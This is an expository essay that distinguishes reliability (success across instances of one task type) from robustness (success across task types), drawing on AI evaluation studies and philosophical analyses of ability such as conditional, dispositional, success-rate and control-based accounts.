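# Reliability and robustness in task competence: success within one kind of task and success across kinds

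## Two questions about being good at a task

A person, animal or machine is reliable if it keeps succeeding at one kind of task, and robust if it also succeeds at other kinds that require the same ability. The difference matters to anyone who judges an ability from a test, such as a teacher, a psychologist who studies children, or an engineer about to deploy an AI system. It also matters in philosophy, where on many accounts, whether someone *can* do something depends on how often, and in what range of circumstances, they would succeed.

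*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a paper on whether language models such as the one behind ChatGPT have minds, describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that the student has mastered the standard operations, but then learns that the student scores no better than chance on other instructors' tests. Understanding now looks like a poor explanation of the good marks. The student may have cheated, or may have memorised the answers to questions the tutor kept reusing.

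We can't diagnose the student's failure without knowing what the other instructors asked, which the story leaves out. Suppose the first tutor's tests consist of sums like 23 + 34. If the other instructors set new sums of the same kind and the student fails them, then the student cannot add two-digit numbers and has only memorized a list of answers. If they set subtractions and long multiplications, a student who fails may still add well.

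A *task type* is a set of problems that a tester treats as being of one kind, such as adding two two-digit numbers, and an *instance* is a single problem of that type, such as 23 + 34. *Reliability* is consistent success on repeated and new instances of one task type. *Robustness* is success on different task types that use the same ability, in this case arithmetic. The two questions about the student are whether the good marks will continue on more problems of the same type and whether they will carry over to other types. The student with the memorised list is not reliable, while the student who can add but not subtract is reliable at addition but not robust.

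### Four ways to vary a test

A tester who has seen one correct answer can go on in four ways.

| What the tester changes | Example, after a correct answer to 23 + 34 | What success is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same instance again | 23 + 34, a week later | Reliability |
| The numbers: a further instance | 47 + 18 | Reliability |
| The wording: the same instance restated | "What do twenty-three and thirty-four come to?" | Rewording stability |
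| The kind of problem: a new task type | 82 − 45 | Robustness |

Repeating a question is pointless with a pocket calculator but useful with people and language models. People have off days, and language models usually choose their words partly at random, so either can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeating a question can't show whether a student knows how to solve it, because a student who has memorized the answer will pass every time. Different problems of the same kind are a better test of that. There are 8,100 ways to pair one two-digit number with another, which is more than most students will memorize.

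If a student fails at subtraction, that counts against the claim that they can do arithmetic, but not against the narrower claim that they can add.

It is harder to say whether a reworded problem is a repeat or a new kind of task. The problem and its answer stay the same, but the solver has to understand new wording first. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan" to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software. An agent that handles only the first phrase has a fault, but it is hardly failing at a new kind of task. More extensive rewording is less clear. "Ann has 23 stamps and buys 34 more; how many has she now?" requires the same sum as 23 + 34, yet many teachers would treat word problems as a separate type.

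Grzankowski and colleagues describe the same range from minor to major variations in the false-belief test. In this test, a character puts something away, someone moves it in his absence, and the child or model has to predict where he will look for it. Changing the characters' names is a minor variation, while a substantially different scenario, with characters who believe different things, is a major one. The researchers admit that it is unclear how much novelty a fair test needs.

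Some evidence suggests that handling rewording is closer to reliability in practice. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, compared several language models on a range of datasets, using paraphrased questions and altered settings. Models that did well on a task also tended to answer its paraphrases consistently, and competence at the particular task explained this better than any general trait of the model. Part of that link is arithmetic, however. A model that gets 98% of questions right in each of two wordings must get at least 96% right in both, so it has little room to be inconsistent. At 75%, the guaranteed minimum is only 50%. A particular system may also score well in one wording and badly in another, so the correlation does not replace testing paraphrases on the system one means to use.

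Another reason to name *rewording stability* separately is that, unlike reliability and robustness, it does not require success. It means giving the same answer when a tester rewords a problem without changing its meaning, even if that answer is wrong. For example, a student who answers 67 to every phrasing of 23 + 34 is perfectly stable, although the correct answer is 57.

### Other meanings of the same words

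This vocabulary is not standard. The student's story comes from a discussion by Grzankowski and colleagues, who use "robustness" for nearly everything in the table above. They count it as a failure of robustness when a model makes mistakes on new examples of a task, and also when a small change of wording causes mistakes. In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, the philosopher Sophie Kikkert (2022) applies the word both to an agent's control over success on a given occasion and to the availability of the act across varied circumstances.

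Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety. By robustness they mean that an agent keeps performing well under software faults, altered data formats and paraphrase, none of which is a new task type. Their "consistency" concerns repeated runs of the same task and covers part of reliability as defined above. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, define reliability as consistency across trials, robustness as performance under disturbance, and flexibility as success in novel conditions. Their "flexibility" is the closest match to robustness in the sense of success on new task types.

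Other writers speak of depth and breadth. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues (2023) used "depth" for how well a system performs compared with people and "breadth" for how general its abilities are, which they graded only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected that generality comes in more than two grades and proposed five. A system at their second level masters a closely related set of tasks, such as board games, while one at the fifth can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. The *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation*, which deals with language-processing software, uses "depth" in an older sense, in which a program does a task deeply if its output captures certain details and shallowly if it leaves them out. An engineer could therefore deliberately aim for a parser (a program that works out the grammar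 of a sentence) that is shallow and robust.

These differences can produce disagreements that are partly about terminology. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness follows automatically once a model masters a task. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. These conclusions seem to conflict if robustness and reliability are treated as near-synonyms, but Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score also counts agreement between repeated runs and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. They say that consistency and predictability, rather than robustness, most need work.

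### Choosing between two systems

Suppose a tester gives two systems a large number of additions and a large number of subtractions, with these (invented) results:

| | Additions correct | Subtractions correct |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 98% | 20% |
| System B | 75% | 75% |

A business that needs only addition should take system A. In a thousand sums, A will make about 20 mistakes and B about 250, and A's weakness at subtraction won't affect the business. Chollet (2019) states in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that performance on a specific task is the right measure if and only if handling that task as first specified is the whole aim.

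That condition is easy to break. Let *q* be the share of subtractions in the work. System A's error rate is then 0.02(1 − *q*) + 0.80*q*, while B's stays at 0.25. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, A is the better choice only while *q* is below about 0.29. Meertens and colleagues doubt that many jobs stay fixed as the example assumes. Even specialised systems often work in changing surroundings and alongside other agents, so success at a single task already draws on more general abilities.

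An employer can at least plan around A's uneven record. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) recommends comparing a job's demands with a profile of what a system can do, much as one can predict that an athlete who can jump at most two metres will fail at three. On this view, employers should care more about predictability than about reliability itself. A manager using system A knows to send the subtractions to someone else, but can't predict where B will make mistakes.

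B's results are better evidence of general competence in arithmetic than A's. A fails four subtractions in five, and its 98% score does little to make up for that. Chollet explains that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a single task without necessarily improving its ability to deal with other tasks. Two scores of 75% are harder to produce this way, though a developer could train for both tasks. The evidence for B is still modest, because two task types are a small sample of arithmetic and B gets a quarter of the problems wrong.

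Real results can look like A's. *ROSWORLD* (2026) reports on five AI models that each attempted the same 40 computer tasks under different conditions. The models completed 185 of 200 attempts when working directly in the software. When they had to carry out the tasks physically, they completed 49 using one arm with a probe and 47 using two arms with hands, a fall from 92.5% to about 24%. The physical version could be considered a new type of task, or the same type with an added obstacle, since a model may choose the right key but fail the task because the arm misses it.

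### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky supplied the standard terms for this kind of doubt in 1965. *Competence* is the underlying capacity, and *performance* is what an observer sees of it on a particular occasion, under particular conditions. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence late at night still knows the language. Reliability and robustness, as a tester records them, both describe performance. The tester infers competence from that record and can overestimate or underestimate it.

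A test can miss a competence that is there. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a child who fails a false-belief test because she does not understand the experimenter's wording. Many language models have failed to count the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception, because a model receives text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters.

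Psychologists call such extra burdens task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested models on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgements of grammar, using more and less demanding methods of evaluation. Models scored lower under the more demanding methods, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and less training data. Unequal demands can also distort comparisons between people and machines. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses a result in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses, but only the people had received additional context.

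The opposite mistake is to see a competence that isn't there, as the tutor did. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that high accuracy on a syntax test does not establish grammatical competence unless the tester has ruled out shallow rules of thumb that give the same answers.

Researchers disagree about whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir's view that their behaviour directly reflects their competence, so that any failure is a failure of competence. The paper suggests instead that the probabilities a model assigns to every string of words could count as its competence, and its replies to typed questions as performance. A model may assign a higher probability to the right sentence than to the wrong one and still answer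 badly when asked which is right.

The gap Hu and Frank found is awkward for Katzir because the same model scores differently depending on how researchers ask the question. He could answer that handling the question is part of the competence. That is reasonable from the point of view of a customer, who needs the reply and has no use for the probabilities behind it. The two sides may agree on every measurement, but they disagree about whether the ability at issue is knowing the answer or giving it when asked.

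## Stating which ability is claimed

A test result counts for or against an ability only once someone has said what the ability is, and everyday sentences such as "she can add" leave much of that unsaid. Philosophers have tried to spell out what makes such sentences true. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, describes the task as completing the sentence "an agent has an ability if and only if". The answer has to refer to *possible situations*, meaning ways things might have been, because an agent can have an ability without using it. A swimmer asleep in bed, for example, can still swim. Philosophers disagree about which possible situations matter and in how many of them the agent must succeed.

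Jaster also observes that the two most popular answers developed almost independently. Writers on free will ask what an agent would do if it tried, while logicians and linguists ask what is possible for it.

### What the agent would do if it tried

According to the *conditional analysis*, an agent can do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. G. E. Moore gave the classic version in 1912, and David Hume had anticipated it. Moore wanted to reconcile free will with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Suppose they settled that a man would stay at home last night. It may still be true that he would have gone out if he had chosen to, and for Moore, that means he could have gone out.

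The analysis fits many ordinary cases. People in chains can't walk away, because they would fail if they tried, and most other people can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), even those who reject the analysis have to explain why it comes so close to the truth.

Keith Lehrer objected in 1968 with the case of a man who has a pathological aversion to red sugar balls, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would. But he can't bring himself to choose one, so he is unable to take one. A defender of Moore could say that the man has the physical ability and lacks only a psychological one. That reply saves the analysis by limiting it to physical ability, since in ordinary speech a phobia can make someone unable to do something, just as a locked door can.

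J. L. Austin gives a counterexample in the opposite direction. He misses a very short putt and insists that he could have holed it. Since he did try, it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. One reply is that Austin was good at short putts in general but was unable to hole this one. Austin rejects this reply in a footnote quoted in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (Storrs-Fox 2023): "I am talking about conditions as they precisely were". Some philosophers think he was wrong about this.

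The conditional analysis requires neither reliability nor robustness. On Robert Stalnaker's standard theory, "if she tried, she would succeed" is true when, of all the possible situations in which she tries, she succeeds in the one most like the actual world. If she did try, that situation is the actual one. The analysis therefore implies that an expert who misses one putt in a thousand was unable to hole that putt, and that a beginner who sinks one by luck was able to.

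### What is possible given certain facts

David Lewis in 1976, and the linguist Angelika Kratzer from 1977 onwards, treated "can" as a word for possibility. On their view, an agent can do something if and only if the agent does it in at least one possible situation compatible with certain facts. The conversation determines which facts count. Suppose Jane has cycled for years and a thief has just taken her bicycle. The possibility view explains how "Jane can ride" is true given the facts about her body and training, while "Jane can't ride" is true when the theft is included. It also lets linguists treat the "can" of ability in the same way as the "can" of permission or chance.

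However, requiring success in only one possible situation is a weak condition. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) describes a small child, Susie, who hardly ever hits a dartboard but says she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. Nothing about her body or her position rules it out, so her claim is plainly true on the possibility view, though hardly anyone would agree with her. Counting only normal situations, and treating a bullseye from Susie as abnormal, does not clearly solve the problem. It would be at least as abnormal for a small child to say "The world is everything that is the case", yet Susie certainly can say that, because she speaks English.

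Anthony Kenny had already found a logical problem with the view that ability needs just one suitable situation. If you hold out a pack of cards face down, I can pick a card that is either red or black, but I can't pick a red card or a black card on request. On this view, I can pick a card that is red or black because there is a suitable situation in which I do. The card I pick in that situation has a colour, say red, so there is a suitable situation in which I pick a red card, and it follows that I can pick a red card.

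Mark Brown answered Kenny in 1988 by replacing the single situation with a set of them. On his version, an agent can do something if there is a relevant set of situations and the agent does it in every one. In every situation where I draw a card from the pack, the card is red or black, but it is not red in all of them or black in all of them. The possibility view now gives the right result about the cards, though it requires success in every situation in the set.

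Some people think a fluke should count for something. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, asks what the chance is that Susie will be able to hit the bullseye at three o'clock, given that she hits one about once in a thousand throws. The natural answer is 0.1%, but it should be zero if being able to hit the bullseye required control, which Susie plainly lacks. The evidence isn't strong, since it consists of Mandelkern's own intuition and some informal polling. It also concerns only a single throw at a stated time. He accepts that hitting one bullseye does not show that someone can hit bullseyes in general, and testers usually care about the general ability.

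The original possibility view requires neither reliability nor robustness. Brown's version requires consistency across a set of situations, which may or may not include different kinds of task.

### Whether some available action would do it

Mandelkern and his co-authors think the conditional analysis was on the right track. People hesitate over "Susie can hit the bullseye" about as much as they hesitate over "if Susie tried to hit the bullseye, she would". But they think the analysis goes wrong by considering only attempts at the act itself. In their revised version, an agent can do A if and only if there is some *practically available* action B such that, if the agent tried to do B, it would do A. B may be A itself or a different action.

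This helps with several awkward cases. Taking a sweet is not practically available to the man with the phobia, so he can't take one. A golfer who aimed to the left of a tree and lost the ball to a freak gust could have made the shot, because he would have made it if he had aimed to the right. A healthy man would breathe oddly if he tried to breathe normally for the next five minutes, but he can still do it, because he would breathe normally if he tried to get on with some work.

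Whether an agent has an ability now depends on which actions are available. Suppose Lizzie can press only one of a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. She could press the seventh button, which happens to be the winning one. Most people would still not agree that she can win the prize, since she doesn't know which button to press. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore propose that an action normally counts as available only if the agent could reasonably decide on it with the goal in mind, which requires knowing that the action is a way of reaching the goal.

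That answer seems to conflict with what they say about golf. The golfer had no more reason to expect the gust than Lizzie has to favour button seven. They can reply that "can" has an objective reading, which includes facts unknown to the agent, and a subjective one, which excludes them. On the objective reading, both Lizzie and the golfer could have succeeded. A tester would then have to specify the reading. The distinction matters in practice because a student who has the means of solving a problem but doesn't recognise them as such will fail it.

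The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a deeper objection: saying that an action is practically available to someone is already very close to saying that they can do it, so the definition relies on the idea it was supposed to explain. This is less damaging to a theory of what the word "can" means, which is what Mandelkern and colleagues were offering, than to a theory of what abilities are. Their definition still depends on one attempt, so it requires neither reliability nor robustness. For claims about no particular time, such as "Mary can touch her nose with her tongue", they add an element about what happens in normal circumstances, which is closer to reliability but does not specify a success rate.

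### Abilities as dispositions

A *disposition* is a property such as fragility, which a glass has even when nothing is striking it. Philosophers had found that simple conditionals also fail to define dispositions. A glass stuffed with styrofoam is fragile, but it would not break if struck, because the packing *masks* its fragility. Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin, among others, concluded that the problem was with the conditionals, and that one could still understand abilities as dispositions.

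Fara (2008) holds that an agent has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if she has the disposition to do A when, in C, she tries to. The gust that spoils a good golfer's putt is a mask, like the styrofoam, and leaves the ability intact. The man with the phobia resembles a dead wire that would become live as soon as a conductor touched it. The wire would conduct electricity if tested, but it doesn't have the disposition to do so now. These accounts appeal to testers because they separate failures caused by interference from failures caused by lack of ability.

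Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, objects that people often exercise abilities without trying to. She scratches her nose while thinking about a sentence, which takes a good deal of coordination between arm and fingers, without deciding to do it. A cyclist who nearly slips on a wet road stays upright through a series of small movements she has no time to choose. Fara could answer that his definition covers who *has* an ability, and that the cyclist would also make those movements if she tried. Vetter thinks this leaves us with a way to detect abilities but no account of what they are. She adds that trying to exercise some abilities prevents their exercise, such as the ability to play absent-mindedly with one's jewellery.

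For most testing, detecting an ability would be enough. But the cyclist example shows the risk of testing only what people can do when told to do it.

Dispositional accounts require only loose reliability. An able golfer may miss, just as a fragile glass may survive a knock. Fara's definition does not specify how many misses would rule out the ability. Vihvelin's later definition (2013) comes closer to giving a number. It requires that, in a suitable proportion of test cases, the agent's trying and some lasting internal property of hers together cause her to succeed. Neither definition requires success at more than one kind of act.

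### Success in enough situations

The philosophers John Greco and Ernest Sosa hold, roughly, that knowledge is true belief that a person owes to her intellectual abilities. As Vetter reconstructs their view, an ability is a disposition to succeed in doing something when one does it at all. A good pianist, for example, plays well when she plays. This account explains why one person can be *better* able to play than another, and it covers abilities such as sight, which people exercise without intending to.

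The definition needs careful wording, though. Every case of hitting a bullseye is a success, so a definition that counted only those cases would make everyone perfectly able to hit one. The claim has to be about how many throws land in the bullseye. Describing the action neutrally, as a throw, avoids the problem but requires us to decide what counts as an attempt. Vetter rejects both this view and Fara's.

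Jaster defines ability in terms of a success rate. An agent has the ability to do A if and only if it does A in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to do A. A golfer can miss one putt and still have a high success rate, and a dart player can hit the target once by luck despite a low one. The definition also gives the right result for the cards. I succeed in half the relevant situations when I intend to pick a red card, and in all of them when I intend to pick one that is red or black, so with any threshold above a half I have only the second ability. For things that agents do without intending to, Jaster replaces the intention with a suitable trigger, such as eating something in the case of digestion.

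Jaster lets the context determine how often someone must succeed to count as able, so the threshold is very different for a surgeon and a weekend darts player. Kikkert objects that a single success rate cannot capture both control on one occasion and success across varied circumstances.

This is the clearest case of an account that requires reliability. Whether it also requires robustness depends on the act. Adding two-digit numbers does not require it. If the act is solving arithmetic problems, the relevant situations should include subtraction, but even then an overall success rate can hide failure on one kind of problem. If 90% of the relevant problems are additions, someone who can add perfectly and do nothing else will meet a 90% threshold and count as able to do arithmetic. The definition ensures robustness only if the tester also requires a minimum success rate on each kind of problem.

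### Habits and intelligent capacities

In all these definitions, the agent has to do one thing, called A. Gilbert Ryle had earlier drawn attention to abilities that people use to do many different things. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he contrasted habits with intelligent capacities. A person acting from habit does the same thing in the same way each time. Recruits acquire habits by drill when they repeat the same rifle movement, and children learn multiplication tables in much the same way. Training, by contrast, produces people who adjust what they do to the situation and keep learning from it.

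In Ryle's example, someone watches a soldier hit the bullseye and wonders whether it was luck or skill. A skilled marksman will probably hit it or come close again, even if the wind picks up or the target moves. After a poor shot, he corrects the next one. He can also tell the man beside him how much to allow for the wind. The further shots are evidence of reliability, while the advice is evidence of robustness because giving it is a different kind of task. Ryle treats both as relevant to whether the soldier has the skill.

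Ryle's point is an early form of the idea that competence needs breadth, but it would be a poor definition of ability in general. People can raise an arm or recite a poem from memory, and they exercise each of these abilities in only one way. The point still holds if we limit it to skills that call for judgement.

Success on another kind of task supports an ability claim only if both tasks draw on the ability claimed. A retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope still knows how to ski and can teach others. She seems to be a counterexample to Ryle's view that knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. One reply is that she can ski in a sense, since she would succeed in suitable circumstances that no longer hold, such as having a younger body. Even so, her excellent advice is poor evidence that she could ski down a mountain this afternoon.

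### Two meanings of "general ability"

A trained tennis player standing on court with a racket and a ball can serve. So can a trained player miles from any court with no racket, though in another sense she obviously can't. Philosophers say both have the *general* ability to serve, but only the player on court has the *specific* ability. The difference is between what agents can do hypothetically and what they can do as things stand.

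Kittle's *Abilities to do otherwise* shows that "general" can also mean broad, which people often confuse with the hypothetical sense. Someone lying in bed may have both the ability to walk up a gentle slope and the ability to walk up the same slope at 6 miles an hour against a 12-mile-an-hour wind, so both abilities are general in the hypothetical sense. But the first is also more general in the sense of breadth, because people can exercise it in a far wider range of circumstances. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a perfect court has an ability that is general in the hypothetical sense but narrow in range.

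The terms "local" and "global" add to the confusion because writers use them for different distinctions. Whittle (2010) uses them in *Dispositional Abilities* to argue against dispositional accounts of free will, and Kittle lists her "local" among the names for what an agent can do in its particular circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "local" for narrow ranges and "global" for wide ones.

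A tester needs both distinctions. A child with a fever who does badly at sums may lack the specific ability to add today while keeping the general one. If she can add only in a quiet room with the numbers set out in columns, her ability has a narrow range, and it will still be narrow when the fever has gone. A wide range of circumstances is also different from robustness. A student who adds correctly on paper, aloud, and on a noisy bus is still succeeding at only one kind of task.

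Kittle argues that circumstances partly define an ability. Nail polish dissolves in water if the temperature and pressure are high enough. If dissolving under some conditions were enough to count as soluble, practically every solid would be soluble. When people say that salt is soluble and nail polish isn't, they have ordinary conditions in mind. The same applies to people's abilities. Ann wants to take her frail father Julian out for coffee and asks her brother whether Julian can walk. She means fifty metres or less on the flat, from the house to the car and from the car to the café. Her brother, who has a steep driveway, might use the same words to ask whether Julian can walk up it, and the answer could be different.

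This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to set aside failures due to interference. Marty can memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards, except when there is a lot of noise. On Vihvelin's definition he has the ability if he succeeds in a suitable proportion of test cases, but this leaves open whether noisy rooms count as test cases. If Marty is entering a memory competition held in silence, a sudden bang during practice merely interferes with an ability he has. If he hopes to use his memory in a casino, he will have to memorise cards in noise, and he lacks the ability he needs. Studying Marty won't decide between these descriptions, because someone has to say which ability is in question before anyone can tell interference from inability.

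### Degrees of ability

Suppose Austin and a professional, Bennett, face the same short putt. Both are able to hole it, but Bennett is better able to because she is less likely to miss. Storrs-Fox calls an ability *fallible* to the extent that it is liable to fail. A perfect golfer's ability would be infallible, and someone who cannot hole the putt at all has no ability to be graded in this way. On this view, Austin's missed putt does not show that he was unable to hole it, because a fallible ability sometimes fails.

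Storrs-Fox argues that counting the failures in Jaster's proportion leaves out some of an agent's fallibility, because the proportion covers only the relevant situations in which the agent intends to do A. Emma has nothing against red sugar balls, and she succeeds whenever she tries to take one, but her attention sometimes slips before she has formed any intention. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this happens in 10 out of 100 situations and that she takes a ball in the other 90. Her ability then counts as infallible because she succeeds in all 90 situations in which she intends to take a ball, even though she fails to take one in the other 10 for reasons unrelated to whether she wants one.

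His own measure starts from a successful performance and asks how easily it could have failed. Take the situations close to the success, meaning those that could easily have come about. Let *s* be the number in which the agent succeeds and *u* the number in which it fails unintentionally. The *fragility* of the success is then

*u* / (*s* + *u*).

With infinitely many possible situations, *s* and *u* would have to be proportions, and Storrs-Fox assumes that this can be made to work. Emma's fragility is 10/100, or 0.1. Deliberate failures don't count, because a putt that Bennett misses on purpose to spare Austin's feelings is no evidence of how well she can putt.

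The fallibility of the ability is the fragility of the agent's *least* fragile success. Storrs-Fox chooses the least fragile because learning a worse method does not make anyone less able. If Austin learns a risky trick shot, he can still hole the putt in the ordinary way, so he is as good at holing it as before. He is only more *flexible*, since he now has two ways to do it.

A score sheet can easily obscure this. Suppose Austin holes 90% of his putts with the ordinary stroke and 20% with the trick shot, and uses each half the time. He will hole 55% overall. That figure is useful to someone who has bet on him, but his rate with the ordinary stroke is a better measure of how well he *can* putt.

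Storrs-Fox acknowledges a gap in the measure. A person who doesn't know the code to a safe can type 83463 with almost no risk of error. If 83463 happens to be the code, the measure implies that she is almost infallibly able to open the safe, which is false in one obvious sense. The case of Lizzie and her hundred buttons raises the same problem. Until someone solves it, a low failure rate on the movements that would produce a result is not enough to show an ability to produce that result.

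Fallibility corresponds to reliability. It doesn't measure the range of circumstances in which an agent can succeed or the number of different tasks it can do, and an ability can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. For example, Bennett might be nearly infallible on dry grass but almost always fail in the rain.

### What to state before testing

An ability claim can be tested when it states the act, the range of circumstances and the required success rate. Here are three possible claims about the same student, with invented figures.

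| Claim | Act | Circumstances | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She can add" | Adding two two-digit numbers | Problems written in figures, quiet room, one minute each | At least 95% |
| "She can add up at the market stall" | Adding two two-digit numbers | Prices called out by customers, noise, a queue | At least 99% |
| "She can do arithmetic" | Adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing two-digit numbers | Problems in figures or in words, quiet room | At least 90% on each operation |

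The student could satisfy any one of these claims without satisfying the others. The claim about the market stall involves the same act as the claim that she can add, but it requires her to tolerate more noise and make fewer mistakes. Only the claim about arithmetic requires robustness, and it sets a success rate for each operation so that good marks in addition can't make up for failure in division.

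The purpose has to determine the required success rate. In ordinary speech the threshold is vague and shifts. Storrs-Fox gives the example of someone aiming at a pigeon on a distant roof, who might hit it but would usually be wrong to say "I can hit it". A tester needs a fixed threshold, because otherwise a student with 93% would pass or fail depending on the tester's mood.

All three parts should be written down before the results come in. Otherwise, when the student does badly at the stall, her teacher can blame the noise and her employer can say she can't add, and both will be right because they are talking about different abilities.

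## Control on one occasion and success across circumstances

A success rate measures how often someone succeeds in a range of circumstances, but it doesn't show whether any particular success came from skill or luck. A beginner might happen to solve a Rubik's cube while blindfolded and balancing on one leg. She was able to solve it in one sense, since she did, but she doesn't have a lasting ability, like reading Urdu or playing the saxophone, that we would expect her to be able to use again. Kikkert, who gives this example, argues that lasting abilities can be robust in two respects. Someone may succeed securely on one occasion, so that small differences would not have made her fail, and she may be able to succeed in many different circumstances.

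### Two surgeons and one measure

Suppose surgeon A has the better overall record at a certain operation, while surgeon B does better than A on one type of patient. Each is the more able surgeon in some respect, but Kikkert argues that this does not show that ability has two dimensions, because both comparisons use the same quantity, a success rate, over different groups of patients. Similarly, we might compare the rainfall in two towns over a year and then over May. Comparing the surgeons on more groups of patients would not add a new quantity.

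*Having* an ability is different from *exercising* it. Suppose a surgeon with an excellent record operates successfully this morning. We know from her record what to expect from her, but this particular success could still be due to luck, for example if her hand slipped and the blade happened to miss an artery. Several philosophers hold that a success is an exercise of ability only if the agent would also have succeeded in similar situations. They then have to specify how many of those situations she would have to succeed in.

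### Small risks on every sentence

Kikkert takes her answer from the theory of knowledge. A belief can be true by luck, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock, and many philosophers think that knowledge requires a *safe* belief. A belief is safe, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, if the person could not easily have believed the same thing falsely, though the condition's main defenders disagree about how to formulate it.

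We might count a belief as safe if it is true in *most* of the nearby possible situations in which the person holds it. But Williamson (2009) points out in *Probability and Danger* that many small risks can add up to a large one. In Kikkert's example, an acrobat on a tightrope has only a small risk of falling at each point, so her belief that she won't fall there counts as safe. Her belief that she won't fall at all may still be unsafe, even though it follows from those beliefs. This is a problem because careful deduction from what we know should give us more knowledge. We could instead require a belief to be true in *every* nearby situation, but that is very demanding. As Kikkert reads him, Williamson settles on a requirement in between, that the belief be true in all of the *very nearest* situations.

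Kikkert applies the same reasoning to a translator who correctly translates a text sentence by sentence. If exercising an ability required success only in most nearby situations, the translator could exercise her ability on every sentence without exercising an ability to translate the text. Someone who gets each sentence right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will translate 200 sentences without a mistake only about 13% of the time, so a flawless translation would be largely luck. Kikkert takes this to show that exercising an ability requires success in all the very nearest situations.

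The argument is less convincing for abilities than for beliefs, because it isn't obvious that skill has to carry over from the parts to the whole. A darts player who hits the treble twenty on nine throws out of ten shows skill with each hit, but if she hit it fifty times in a row, we would say she had also been lucky. We could say the same of the translator.

Requiring success in all the nearest situations also faces a difficulty that Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, raise about knowledge. According to physics, a dropped marble has a tiny chance of passing through the floor. If enough people each drop a marble, each believing that his own will land on the floor, at least one marble will very likely go through. Whatever is very likely could easily happen, so in some near situation a marble goes through and someone's belief is false. At least one of these people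 therefore doesn't know where his marble will land, although he is no worse placed than someone who drops a marble alone.

The same problem arises with the translator's sentences. She has an 87% chance of making a mistake somewhere, so there should be a very near situation in which she gets some sentence wrong. If so, she didn't exercise her ability on that sentence, however well she actually translated it.

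Kikkert could reply that how near a possibility is does not depend on how probable it is. Williamson takes this view of safety, and he accepts that people sometimes know things that were objectively improbable. *Three conceptions of risk* uses the example of a fair lottery, where selling more tickets lowers each ticket's chance of winning but leaves a win just as close to the actual situation. If slips of attention are remote in this sense, the translator can have exercised her ability on all 200 sentences even though a mistake was likely. This reply makes the account consistent, but a client who needs an accurate translation of a contract will care more about the 87% chance of a mistake.

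### Local control and global availability

Philosophers usually say that having an ability requires success in some proportion of situations, while Kikkert argues that exercising it requires success in all of the very nearest ones. These requirements seem to conflict, especially for what an agent can do here and now. If having such an ability means that the agent could exercise it, a high proportion of successes isn't enough, because an agent might succeed in nine situations out of ten without any of those successes being secure.

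Kikkert's solution is to measure two things. An agent has *local control* over an act if she has the option of doing it in a way that would also succeed in all the nearest situations. The further away the nearest situation in which she fails, the more control she has. The *global availability* of an act is how generally the agent has the option of doing it. Kikkert uses "option" to mean, roughly, an act that the agent does or could choose to do. For example, someone who cycles to work already had the option of cycling when she was deciding whether to take the bus.

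We can therefore mean four things when we say that someone is able to do something.

| Ascription | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| She has the option | She does the act or could choose to | Rolling a six with a fair die, on an occasion when she rolls one |
| She has the option, with control | She would also succeed in all the very nearest situations | A learner driver parking in an easy space |
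| She generally has the option | The act is open to her in varied circumstances | Rolling lower than six with a fair die |
| She generally has the option, with control | She can succeed securely in varied circumstances | An experienced driver parking |

The learner has control without wide availability. She parks well enough that she would still have succeeded if the space had been slightly shorter, but she may have no way of parking on a hill or in heavy traffic. A player trying to roll lower than six on a die will succeed five times in six almost anywhere, but she never controls the result. Better odds wouldn't give her control. Rolling lower than a million on a million-sided die is almost certain, but it is still a matter of luck.

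Control always implies some availability, because the nearest situations are themselves circumstances in which the agent can succeed, but there can be availability without any control.

A driving instructor can test control and availability separately. He can get evidence about a learner's control by having her park in the same space ten times from slightly different starting positions, and about availability by taking her to ten different streets. A score of 70% across the ten streets could come from a driver who parks securely in seven of them and can't park in the other three, or from one who has a 70% chance of success in every street. Ten successes in one space are evidence of control but don't prove it, because the instructor can't test every very similar situation.

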